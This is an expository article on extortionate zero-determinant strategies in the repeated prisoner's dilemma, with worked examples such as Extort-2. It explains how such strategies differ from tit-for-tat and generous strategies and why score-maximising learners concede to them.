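# Extortion as a Learned Strategy in Repeated Games: How It Differs from Tit-for-Tat and Generosity, and How to Detect It

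## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how strategies are described

An extortionate strategy for a repeated game secures one player a fixed, larger share of any gains from cooperation, while the other player still does best by cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012) derived such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties, in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Learning agents, which are programs that adjust their play to raise their own score, have since arrived at extortionate play by training against other learners. Some notation is needed to distinguish extortion from reciprocity or plain selfishness.

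### The game and its repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Most of the literature uses R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0. Each cell below gives the player's payoff first and the co-player's second.

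| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

Two conditions on the payoffs define the repeated dilemma. The first, T > R > P > S, means that defecting gives a player a higher payoff in a single round whatever the co-player does (5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 by cooperating. The second condition, 2R > T + S, means that steady cooperation also gives each player more than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 a round.

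Repetition changes the incentives because defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. How much it changes them depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know that it lasts exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because no later round can be affected. Nothing done in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that this "backward induction" needs a known last round. It cannot start if the game always continues with some probability w.

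The value of w determines whether defecting is worthwhile against a co-player who copies one's previous move. A single defection gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3). Returning to cooperation then means scoring 0 instead of 3 for one round, but only if the game continues, so the expected loss is 3w. A single defection is therefore worthwhile only when w is below two thirds. Defecting permanently gains the same 2 points but loses 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile only when w is below one half. Most work on extortion takes the limiting case, in which w approaches 1 and the game never ends. Total scores are then infinite, so theorists compare the average score per round.

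### Strategies as four probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far. A memory-one strategy depends on the last round alone. That round had one of four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move written first, so four numbers describe the whole rule: the probabilities (p1, p2, p3, p4) of cooperating after each outcome. Four well-known strategies look like this:

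| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move, so it cooperates exactly when the second letter is C. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). The four numbers don't specify the opening move, so it has to be given separately where it matters.

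Press and Dyson proved that a co-player gains no advantage from having a longer memory than a memory-one player, who responds only to the last round. Whatever long-memory strategy the co-player uses, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same scores. This is because the memory-one player cannot distinguish the co-player's use of older history from random choice. A player who finds a good memory-one rule therefore need not worry about co-players who remember more rounds.

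### From two strategies to two scores

Once both players have fixed a memory-one strategy, the outcome of each round depends only on the outcome of the one before. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. Write the co-player's strategy as (q1, q2, q3, q4), seen from its own side, so that a round the player records as CD is DC for the co-player. The two players randomise independently, and the chance of any next outcome is the product of two probabilities:

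| Last round | next CC | next CD | next DC | next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p1·q1 | p1·(1 − q1) | (1 − p1)·q1 | (1 − p1)·(1 − q1) |
| **CD** | p2·q3 | p2·(1 − q3) | (1 − p2)·q3 | (1 − p2)·(1 − q3) |
| **DC** | p3·q2 | p3·(1 − q2) | (1 − p3)·q2 | (1 − p3)·(1 − q2) |
| **DD** | p4·q4 | p4·(1 − q4) | (1 − p4)·q4 | (1 − p4)·(1 − q4) |

Over a long game, the four outcomes settle into steady frequencies v1, v2, v3 and v4, which add up to 1. Applying the table for one more round leaves these frequencies unchanged. Together with the payoffs, they determine both players' long-run average scores.

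Player's score = 3·v1 + 0·v2 + 5·v3 + 1·v4

Co-player's score = 3·v1 + 5·v2 + 0·v3 + 1·v4

For example, suppose a player follows tit-for-tat, except that after mutual cooperation it defects one time in five. Its strategy is (4/5, 0, 1, 0). If the co-player always cooperates, only CC and DC can recur. The pair moves from CC to DC with probability 1/5, and always returns from DC to CC. In the long run the pair must leave CC as often as it returns, so v1 × 1/5 = v3. Since v1 and v3 add up to 1, v1 is 5/6 and v3 is 1/6. The player averages (5/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 5), or about 3.33, and the co-player averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

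When the same cheat plays tit-for-tat, both cooperate at first. After the cheat's first defection, tit-for-tat retaliates, the cheat retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between DC and CD forever. Each averages 2.5, so the cheat no longer has an advantage. Tit-for-tat loses nothing by removing that advantage, since unconditional cooperation would also have earned 2.5.

The player's score minus the co-player's is 5·(v3 − v2), and v3 − v2 is the share of rounds in which the player defects minus the share in which the co-player does. So a player scores higher than the co-player if and only if the player defects more often.

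According to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), the long-run frequencies are unique for the vast majority of strategy pairs and depend on the opening only for certain combinations of 0s and 1s. Tit-for-tat against itself is one of these exceptions. The players average 3 each if both open with cooperation, 2.5 if one opens with defection, and 1 if both do. Even a small chance of error removes this dependence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two error-prone tit-for-tat players drift towards 2.25 each, less than the 3 they would earn from steady cooperation. This is the mean of the four payoffs, which two players choosing by coin flip would also earn.

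### Where tit-for-tat got its reputation

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 submitted programs and a random one met in pairs for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat had the best average, 504 points a match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have given 600. Axelrod circulated the results and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63. He credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving readily and being easy to read. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that it did not outscore its co-player in any match of the first tournament. It never could, because each of its defections answers an earlier one by the other side. They also show that the format helped it. When they split the 15 programs into three groups and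 sent the group winners to a final, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the possible draws. Its win in the second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran it 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. But in a field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entrants, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, came only sixteenth, and trained strategies took eleven of the first sixteen places. Tit-for-tat does well when the strategies around it are cooperative, as Axelrod's entrants roughly were.

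### Best responses and naive learners

A best response to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it. The best response to always-cooperate is always-defect, which earns 5 a round. Always-defect is also the best response to a coin-flipper, earning an average of 3, because the coin-flipper does not react to its opponent's moves. Tit-for-tat does react, and the best response to it in a long game is to cooperate throughout, which earns 3 a round. Alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2.5, and the average for constant defection falls to 1. Win-stay-lose-shift is a borderline case under the standard payoffs, because a constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it, which averages the same 3 as cooperation.

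Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. Always-defect paired with itself is an equilibrium, and so is tit-for-tat paired with itself if the players give enough weight to future payoffs. The "folk theorem" of game theory shows that a long repeated game has many equilibria, and according to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, one player earns more than the other in most of them. Unequal outcomes between rational players were therefore familiar well before 2012, when Press and Dyson added a simple rule by which one player can impose the inequality.

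Equilibrium describes where players might come to rest and says little about how they get there. For that one needs a model of learning, and the simplest is the naive learner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define it as an agent that repeatedly adjusts its policy to raise its own expected reward, taking the co-player's current policy as given. If θ stands for the numbers that set the agent's policy (for a memory-one player, its four probabilities) and V for its expected total reward, each update is

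new θ = old θ + δ × (gradient of V with respect to θ),

where the gradient is the direction in which V rises fastest and δ is the size of the step. The co-player's policy enters V, but the learner treats it as a static part of the environment. It makes no allowance for the fact that the co-player may be learning too, or may change its behaviour in reply.

Press and Dyson had already described much the same kind of player, which they called an "evolutionary player". It adjusts its strategy to maximise its own score and does not otherwise consider the other side's score or strategy.

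Two naive learners do badly together. When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of them from random initial policies, both learned to defect with high probability. Part of the reason may be that a random policy, like the coin-flipper, reacts only weakly to what the other side does. Each learner can therefore gain by defecting more at the start of training, and once both have done so, there is no cooperation left to reward. If the co-player's rule is fixed instead, a naive learner moves towards a best response to that rule, so whoever chose the rule strongly influences what the learner ends up doing.

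### What "extortion" means here

Extortion in ordinary speech involves an explicit threat, which Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, contrast with the implicit kind found in the repeated game, where players exchange only moves. The extortioner follows a rule that keeps its gain above the mutual-defection payoff, P, at a fixed multiple of the co-player's gain above P. This multiple, the extortion factor χ, is greater than 1. In Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3, a co-player who cooperates in every round averages about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. Since P is 1, their gains are about 0.91 and 2.73. The co-player can withhold cooperation, but the prospect of losing its own gain along with the extortioner's, entirely if it always defects, acts as a threat.

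An extortionate strategy differs from the cheat in the worked example because it holds its ratio against every co-player. The cheat scored more than an unconditional cooperator, but tit-for-tat reduced it to an equal split without lowering its own score. An extortionate strategy can hold its ratio because it is a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy, a memory-one rule that forces a linear relation between the two players' average scores.

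It is hard to tell from a record of play whether an agent that outscores its co-players extorts them, reciprocates with the odd lapse, or merely defects. An extortioner cooperates often and responds to cooperation, and Hilbe and colleagues stress that it is marked out by a pattern of cooperation and selfishness over many rounds, not by any single selfish decision. Scores are not much better evidence than moves. Against a co-player who always cooperates, a constant defector wins by 5 to 0, the extortioner with χ = 3 by 3.73 to 1.91, and the occasional cheat by 3.33 to 2.5. All three wins show only that the winner defected more often. A high total across many co-players is even weaker evidence, since tit-for-tat topped a tournament without winning a match. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the formal definition requires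 "a precise algebraic relationship" between the cooperation probabilities, which cannot simply be checked because a record of play yields only estimates of them.

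## How to build an extortionate strategy, and why it wins while cooperating most of the time

A player chooses only its own four probabilities, but both players' scores also depend on the co-player's four. Press and Dyson still found a way for one player to fix a relation between the scores. They rewrote the formula for the long-run scores so that one part contained only that player's own probabilities.

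### From the score formula to a straight line

The steady frequencies v1 to v4 stay the same after another round. Press and Dyson subtract 1 from each diagonal entry in the table of transition probabilities, which gives linear equations that the frequencies must satisfy. They solve these with determinants. A determinant is a single number computed from a square grid of numbers. It doesn't change when one column is added to another, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another.

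Adding the CC column to the CD column cancels the co-player's probabilities. In the top row, for example, p1·q1 − 1 plus p1·(1 − q1) equals p1 − 1. Adding the CC column to the DC column cancels the player's probabilities in the same way, so each of the two resulting columns depends on only one player's probabilities. The last column can hold any four numbers f1 to f4, one for each outcome, and the determinant is then proportional to their long-run average, f1·v1 + f2·v2 + f3·v3 + f4·v4.

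| Last round | Shared column | Player's column | Co-player's column | Free column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p1·q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| **CD** | p2·q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| **DC** | p3·q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| **DD** | p4·q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

Write D(f) for this determinant. With the player's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) in the free column, D(f) is proportional to the player's score, and with (3, 5, 0, 1) it is proportional to the co-player's. Dividing by the determinant that has four 1s in the free column gives the actual averages. The same works for any combination of the two scores, with any three numbers α, β and γ:

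α·(player's score) + β·(co-player's score) + γ = D(α·player's payoffs + β·co-player's payoffs + γ) / D(1, 1, 1, 1)

The player now picks its four probabilities so that its own column is a multiple of the free column. The upper determinant is then zero, hence the name "zero-determinant", and the left-hand side must be zero too. The two average scores therefore lie on a straight line, whatever probabilities the co-player uses.

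Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, reach the same result without determinants, and their argument makes it easier to see why the line holds. The player's column lists how far its probability of cooperating moves from one round to the next. After CC the player has just cooperated and will do so again with probability p1, a change of p1 − 1. After DC it has just defected and will cooperate with probability p3, a change of p3. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because nobody can switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between. So

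v1·(1 − p1) + v2·(1 − p2) = v3·p3 + v4·p4,

with switches to defection on the left and switches to cooperation on the right. The co-player influences the frequencies but cannot upset this balance. If the player makes its switching probabilities proportional to some combination of the payoffs, that combination has to average zero as well.

The balance also applies when the determinant formula breaks down. When two tit-for-tat players meet, both determinants are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) discusses this problem with a reader in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The relation that tit-for-tat imposes still holds, because the two players' scores are equal whatever their opening moves.

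A player can use this freedom to set α to 0, which removes its own score from the relation and fixes the co-player's score at a constant. Against the rule (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), for example, a co-player averages exactly 2 however it plays. A player can fix the co-player's score at any value from P to R, but it cannot fix its own. Press recalls finding such rules by accident in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He had written a search program that assumed a player's strategy always affects its own score, and it kept crashing at points that turned out to lie on a plane. He showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. In the same discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak remark that they had known since 1997 how to fix a co-player's score, but not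 how to impose a general linear relation. A co-player whose score is fixed has no incentive to cooperate or defect. Extortion needs a line that slopes upward, so that the co-player can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's.

### The recipe

An extortioner wants its gain above P to equal χ times the co-player's gain above P. Under the standard payoffs, each outcome leaves it ahead of that claim or behind it by the amount in the last column:

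| Outcome | Player's gain above 1 | Co-player's gain above 1 | Player's gain − χ × co-player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 2 | −2(χ − 1) |
| **CD** | −1 | 4 | −(4χ + 1) |
| **DC** | 4 | −1 | χ + 4 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player sets the change in its probability of cooperating equal to φ times this last column, where φ is a small positive number. It then tends to switch to defection after outcomes that leave it short, and back to cooperation after an outcome that puts it ahead. Written out as four probabilities of cooperating, this is Press and Dyson's recipe:

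p = [1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0]

Mutual cooperation leaves the extortioner short of its claim, because both players gain equally and the extortioner claims a larger share. Neither player gains anything from mutual defection, which satisfies the claim exactly, so the extortioner keeps defecting until the co-player cooperates first.

All four entries must lie between 0 and 1. As φ grows, the entry for CD reaches 0 before any other entry reaches its limit, so φ can take any value above 0 up to 1/(4χ + 1). At φ = 0 the recipe would give (1, 1, 0, 0), a player who repeats its opening move forever and imposes no relation between the two players' scores. The same table works for other payoffs once R, S, T and P replace the numbers. *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) corrects an error in the general formula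 that Press and Dyson printed, but the error makes no difference at the standard payoffs.

The extortion factor χ determines how unequal the split is. The role of φ is less obvious, and Press himself called its interpretation "not so clear". It doesn't affect the line or the best scores available, but the balance of switches suggests that it determines how quickly the player acts on a surplus or a shortfall. Over N rounds, the expected numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one, so the player's expected average gain is within 1/(φN) points of χ times the co-player's. In a game of 200 rounds, the error is at most 0.09 points with φ = 1/18. With φ = 1/1000 the bound is 5 points, which is too loose to be useful. An extortioner in a short game should therefore keep φ well away from zero. The same method produces tit-for-tat when χ = 1 and φ is at its maximum of 1/5.

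### Extort-2 worked through

With χ = 2 and φ = 1/18 (half its maximum), the recipe gives (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). This rule is called Extort-2, a name from a tournament that the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012.

Suppose first that the co-player always cooperates, so only CC and DC can recur. Extort-2 moves from CC to DC with probability 1/9 and from DC back to CC with probability 1/3. In the long run, these two switches are equally frequent, so v1/9 = v3/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore three times as common as exploitation, with v1 = 3/4 and v3 = 1/4.

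Extort-2's score = (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 5) = 3.5

Co-player's score = (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 0) = 2.25

The gains above 1 are 2.5 and 1.25, a ratio of two to one, and Extort-2 has cooperated in 75% of rounds.

Against a constant defector, only CD and DD can occur. Extort-2 may cooperate for a few rounds at the start, but after each of them it defects with probability 1/2, and once both have defected it never cooperates again. The early losses vanish from the long-run average, and both players end at 1. A co-player who flips a coin each round falls in between:

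| Co-player | Rounds in which Extort-2 cooperates | Extort-2's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 75% | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Flips a coin | 35% | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always defects | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every row Extort-2's gain is twice the co-player's. The co-player chooses how far up the line the two of them go.

Extort-2 can average more than the cooperative score of 3 because it has a one-in-nine chance of defecting after mutual cooperation. If that chance were zero, play against someone who always cooperates would settle into mutual cooperation, and both players would average 3. With it, a cycle lasts twelve rounds on average, with nine rounds of mutual cooperation followed by three in which Extort-2 defects and the co-player cooperates. Extort-2 collects 42 points per cycle and the co-player 27, where unbroken cooperation would have given them 36 each. Extort-2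 therefore gains 6 points and the co-player loses 9, so their combined total falls by 3.

The balance of switches prevents a co-player from doing better by striking back or by occasionally taking 5 points while the extortioner cooperates. For Extort-2, the balance is v1/9 + v2/2 = v3/3, so every round of mutual cooperation brings a third of a round of DC, in which the co-player scores 0. Every round in which the co-player exploits Extort-2 brings one and a half rounds of DC.

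| Outcome | Rounds of DC that come with it | Co-player's points | Co-player's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of CC | 1/3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| One round of CD | 3/2 | 5 | 2.00 |
| One round of DD | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The co-player's long-run score is a weighted average of 2.25, 2 and 1. It cannot exceed 2.25, and full cooperation earns exactly that.

Conceding lowers the co-player's score at first, so a co-player who looks only one round ahead would never start. From mutual defection, the co-player has to cooperate alone for three rounds on average, scoring 0 instead of 1 in each, before Extort-2 joins in. Mutual cooperation then lasts nine rounds on average, and the co-player scores 3 instead of 1 in each. The co-player therefore gives up 3 points and gains 18. The net gain of 15 points over twelve rounds is 1.25 per round, which raises the co-player's average score from 1 to 2.25.

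### Greedier extortioners and the ceiling

Press and Dyson's example uses χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, which gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against a full cooperator, play moves from CC to DC with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26. The strategy therefore cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, or about 64%. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, while the co-player averages 21/11 (about 1.91).

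For any χ, the best scores available under the standard payoffs are

Extortioner's score = (2 + 13χ) / (2 + 3χ)

Co-player's score = (12 + 3χ) / (2 + 3χ)

and the extortioner cooperates in a share (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2) of the rounds.

| χ | Rounds in which the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
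| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 34% | 4.31 | 1.03 |
| No limit | 33% | 4.33 | 1.00 |

An extortioner therefore cooperates in most rounds only if χ is below 6 and the co-player has conceded. The players' combined score falls as χ rises, from 6 at χ = 1 towards 5.33, because a round of DC yields 5 points in total and a round of CC yields 6. Chen and Zinger describe this loss as welfare destroyed by extortion.

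As the extortion factor χ grows, the extortioner's score against a full cooperator approaches 13/3, about 4.33, but never reaches it. Any co-player can secure 1 a round by always defecting, so no strategy can push a co-player who watches its own score below that. A full cooperator averages 1 when the extortioner cooperates in a third of the rounds, and the extortioner then averages (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 5) = 13/3. At that limit, the co-player gains nothing by cooperating. Its gain from full cooperation is 10/(3χ + 2), which is 1.25 at χ = 2, 0.31 at χ = 10 and 0.03 at χ = 100. Raising χ from 10 to 20 would add only 0.1 to the extortioner's score while roughly halving the co-player's incentive to cooperate. Very high extortion factors therefore look unattractive, at least against a co-player who learns slowly or makes mistakes.

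A constant defector would earn 5 against a full cooperator, more than any extortioner would. So extortion is not the best reply to the cooperation it produces, and Hilbe and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that a successful extortioner will be tempted to switch to constant defection. If the co-player is still adapting, that switch removes the co-player's reason to cooperate.

### Why a longer memory does not help

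The balance of switches also explains why a longer memory gives the co-player no advantage. A co-player who remembers a thousand rounds might cooperate only after some intricate pattern of earlier moves, but Extort-2 still defects with probability 1/9 after CC and returns to cooperation with probability 1/3 after DC. The balance depends only on Extort-2's probabilities and the frequencies of the four outcomes, not on how the co-player chose its moves. The payoffs therefore stay on the same line, and the co-player's maximum is still 2.25.

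Press and Dyson prove their general theorem on memory by averaging the co-player's behaviour over everything the extortioner doesn't remember. A similar proof covers a co-player who changes its strategy from one move to the next to try to keep the frequencies from settling. In the Edge discussion, Press passes on a simpler intuition from the economist Drew Fudenberg, that only the players' own reactions link one round of a purely repeated game to the next, so a player has reason to use the past only if the other player does.

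The theorem assumes that the extortioner's rule stays fixed. If the extortioner might relent, a co-player who recognizes this has reason to hold out. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

### Whether a learner finds its way to concession

Even when full cooperation is the best reply, a naive learner may never discover it. A learner that changes its policy in small steps could in principle get stuck at a poor one while much better policies lie further away.

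Press and Dyson tested this by simulation. They fixed an extortioner with χ = 5 and let the co-player climb the gradient of its own score, starting from constant defection. The gradient's direction depends on how easily the co-player can change each of its four probabilities, so they plotted ten runs with different weights. All ten ended at the maximum scores, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the co-player, as did many more runs that they did not plot. They wrote that they had no proof that a rising path to the maximum exists in every case.

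They did calculate the first step. For a constant defector, the only change that immediately raises its score is to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection, and the slope in that direction is 15/(4χ + 1). Against Extort-2, the co-player loses 1 point by cooperating once. One time in three, Extort-2 cooperates in the next round, and the co-player, which is otherwise still defecting, then gets 5 points instead of 1 for an average of two rounds. The expected gain is 8/3 points, which exceeds the 1 point lost. So the learner's first cooperative moves raise its score because they lead the extortioner to cooperate with a defector. Cooperating after other outcomes is rewarded only once the learner has moved away from constant defection. The initial slope also falls as χ rises, from 1.67 at χ = 2 to 0.71 at χ = 5.

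Chen and Zinger supplied the missing proof and went further, showing that every path leads to concession if the learner's score keeps rising, the learner does not stop while it can still improve, and its steps do not shrink to nothing. Knowing only that some path leads there would not be enough for an extortioner, since the learner might take a different one and get stuck. They worked out how the learner's score changes with each of its four probabilities, then split each slope into simple factors whose signs they could check at the corners of the space of strategies. Wherever the score formula is well defined, raising any of the four probabilities never lowers the learner's score, and raising at least one of them increases it, so the learner cannot get stuck at a local maximum short of concession.

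The learner's strategy need not become unconditional cooperation. Against Extort-2, it ends with q1 = q2 = 1, which means the learner cooperates whenever it cooperated in the previous round. The other two probabilities apply only after the learner defects. Since it eventually stops defecting, they can take any values that still let play settle into this pattern.

The proof requires 2P < S + T < 2R, which the standard payoffs satisfy (2 < 5 < 6), and the lower limit matters in practice. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* tests payoffs of R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, where mutual defection is nearly as good as mutual cooperation and S + T is less than 2P. The simulations ran gradient climbers against 100 zero-determinant rules with χ from 1 to 20, using 100 random starting points for each rule. Some learners got stuck at mutual defection against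 every rule, about 15% of them on average. A constant defector can get stuck because the slope of the first step is proportional to S + T − 2P, which is negative for these payoffs.

Even under the standard payoffs, the guarantee applies only to zero-determinant strategies. The same paper describes a player using (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), who almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation and almost never otherwise. A co-player who cooperates with this player averages 2.57, but about 61% of the simulated learners settled on repeated defection and averaged 1.06. A player who merely resembles an extortioner may therefore fail to get the concession an exact one would.

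Chen and Zinger also assume that a distant round counts as much as the next one. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends the result to players who discount future payoffs. All of these results concern learners who can follow the true slope of their score against a fixed rule. A learner that must estimate the slope from a limited number of games has much less information.

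### In what sense extortion "dominates"

The title of Press and Dyson's paper says that extortionate strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and some readers concluded that these strategies had beaten tit-for-tat. William Poundstone summed up the finding on Edge as "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Shulman thought the paper astounding, but he wrote his post because claims like this annoyed him. He objected less to the word "dominate" than to the idea that extortion trumps tit-for-tat. He argued that tit-for-tat earned its reputation by collecting points across many co-players. Extortion can "beat" it, he said, only at finishing ahead of one co-player at a time, which tit-for-tat was never known for.

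He is right, as the two lines show. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' scores equal, while Extort-2 keeps its own gain above 1 at twice its opponent's. When they meet, both conditions can hold only if neither player gains, so each scores 1, whereas two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation score 3 each.

Hilbe and colleagues raised a separate objection to the word "dominate" in 2013. In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it earns at least as much against every possible co-player. Extort-2 doesn't dominate constant defection, since it earns 3.5 against a full cooperator and constant defection earns 5. Press and Dyson mean that the extortioner never ends up with less than the co-player it is facing, which is equally true of a constant defector. Their new result is that a co-player who pursues its own score ends up cooperating with the extortioner, which then earns more than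 the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. A constant defector gets 1 from the same co-player. Shulman acknowledges that extortion can exploit a wider range of opponents than constant defection can, in particular those that adapt.

Sigmund and Nowak's one quibble with the title was the word "evolutionary". Evolution happens to populations, where successful extortioners would multiply and increasingly meet one another, with nothing to gain. The title is accurate for one fixed extortioner facing one co-player who adapts, but misleading as a ranking of strategies across many opponents.

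## How extortion, tit-for-tat and generosity differ in play

The 2012 tournament that gave Extort-2 its name also included a generous counterpart, ZD-GTFT-2. Extort-2 takes the larger share of whatever the two players gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. ZD-GTFT-2 also enforces an unequal split, but it takes on most of the shortfall when the players score below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. Tit-for-tat keeps the two scores equal. *Overview of past Tournaments*, from the documentation for the Axelrod-Python software library of strategies, gives the probabilities for the two ZD strategies, which the table lists beside tit-for-tat's.

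| Last round (own move first) | Extort-2 | Tit-for-tat | ZD-GTFT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 8/9 | 1 | 1 |
| **CD** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **DC** | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

### The four situations

After a round of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat and ZD-GTFT-2 always cooperate again, so a co-player who keeps cooperating averages 3 points per round with either of them. Extort-2 defects one time in nine after such a round, and its profit depends on those defections.

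Surprisingly, Extort-2 is the most lenient of the three when it cooperates and its opponent defects. It cooperates again half the time, while ZD-GTFT-2 does so one time in eight and tit-for-tat never does. Extort-2 still comes out ahead because it later exploits its opponent for at least one and a half rounds for each round in which it is exploited. Tit-for-tat does so for one round, and ZD-GTFT-2 for at most seven eighths of a round, or less if the players also spend time in mutual defection.

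Extort-2 gains its advantage after it has defected on a cooperator. Tit-for-tat and ZD-GTFT-2 return to cooperation in the next round, but Extort-2 does so only one time in three, so a co-player who keeps cooperating scores 0 for three rounds on average. Tit-for-tat defects on a cooperator only in answer to an earlier defection, while Extort-2 often starts defecting unprovoked.

After mutual defection, neither Extort-2 nor tit-for-tat cooperates first. If the co-player does, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, while Extort-2 takes three rounds on average. ZD-GTFT-2 cooperates one time in four after mutual defection, even if the co-player doesn't start. This gets it out of deadlocks, but gives a constant defector 5 points each time ZD-GTFT-2 cooperates. Against such a co-player, ZD-GTFT-2 cooperates in two ninths of all rounds and averages 0.78 points, less than the 1 it would get by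 always defecting.

These responses can vary a good deal without changing the relation between the players' scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists a generous strategy, GEN-2, with probabilities (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8). After it cooperates and the co-player defects, GEN-2 cooperates again more than half the time, but after it defects and the co-player cooperates, it cooperates only half the time. In the long run it still imposes exactly the same relation between the scores as ZD-GTFT-2.

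### The three score lines

The relations that the three strategies impose are:

Extort-2: own score − 1 = 2 × (co-player's score − 1)

Tit-for-tat: own score = co-player's score

ZD-GTFT-2: 3 − own score = 2 × (3 − co-player's score)

The generous line follows from ZD-GTFT-2's four probabilities by the same balance argument as the extortionate one. Suppose ZD-GTFT-2's payoff falls short of 3 by χ times as much as the co-player's does. For each outcome, the table compares the resulting change in ZD-GTFT-2's probability of cooperating with how far the outcome departs from this relation.

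| Outcome | Change in probability of cooperating | Own shortfall | Co-player's shortfall | χ × co-player's shortfall − own shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CD** | 1/8 − 1 = −7/8 | 3 | −2 | −(2χ + 3) |
| **DC** | 1 − 0 = 1 | −2 | 3 | 3χ + 2 |
| **DD** | 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2χ − 2 |

The strategy enforces the relation if the last column is proportional to the column of changes. For the CD and DC rows, this requires (2χ + 3)/(3χ + 2) = 7/8, so χ = 2. The last column is then 0, −7, 8, 2, which is eight times the change in every row, including DD. The changes average zero over a long game, so the last column does too, and ZD-GTFT-2's shortfall must be twice the co-player's.

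The same ratio appears after a single defection. Suppose a co-player who otherwise always cooperates defects once against ZD-GTFT-2. The co-player gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round if ZD-GTFT-2 retaliates, which it does with probability 7/8. The co-player's expected net loss is therefore 0.625 points. ZD-GTFT-2 loses 3 points and regains 2 if it retaliates, for an expected net loss of 1.25. Against tit-for-tat, the same defection leaves each player with a net loss of 1 point.

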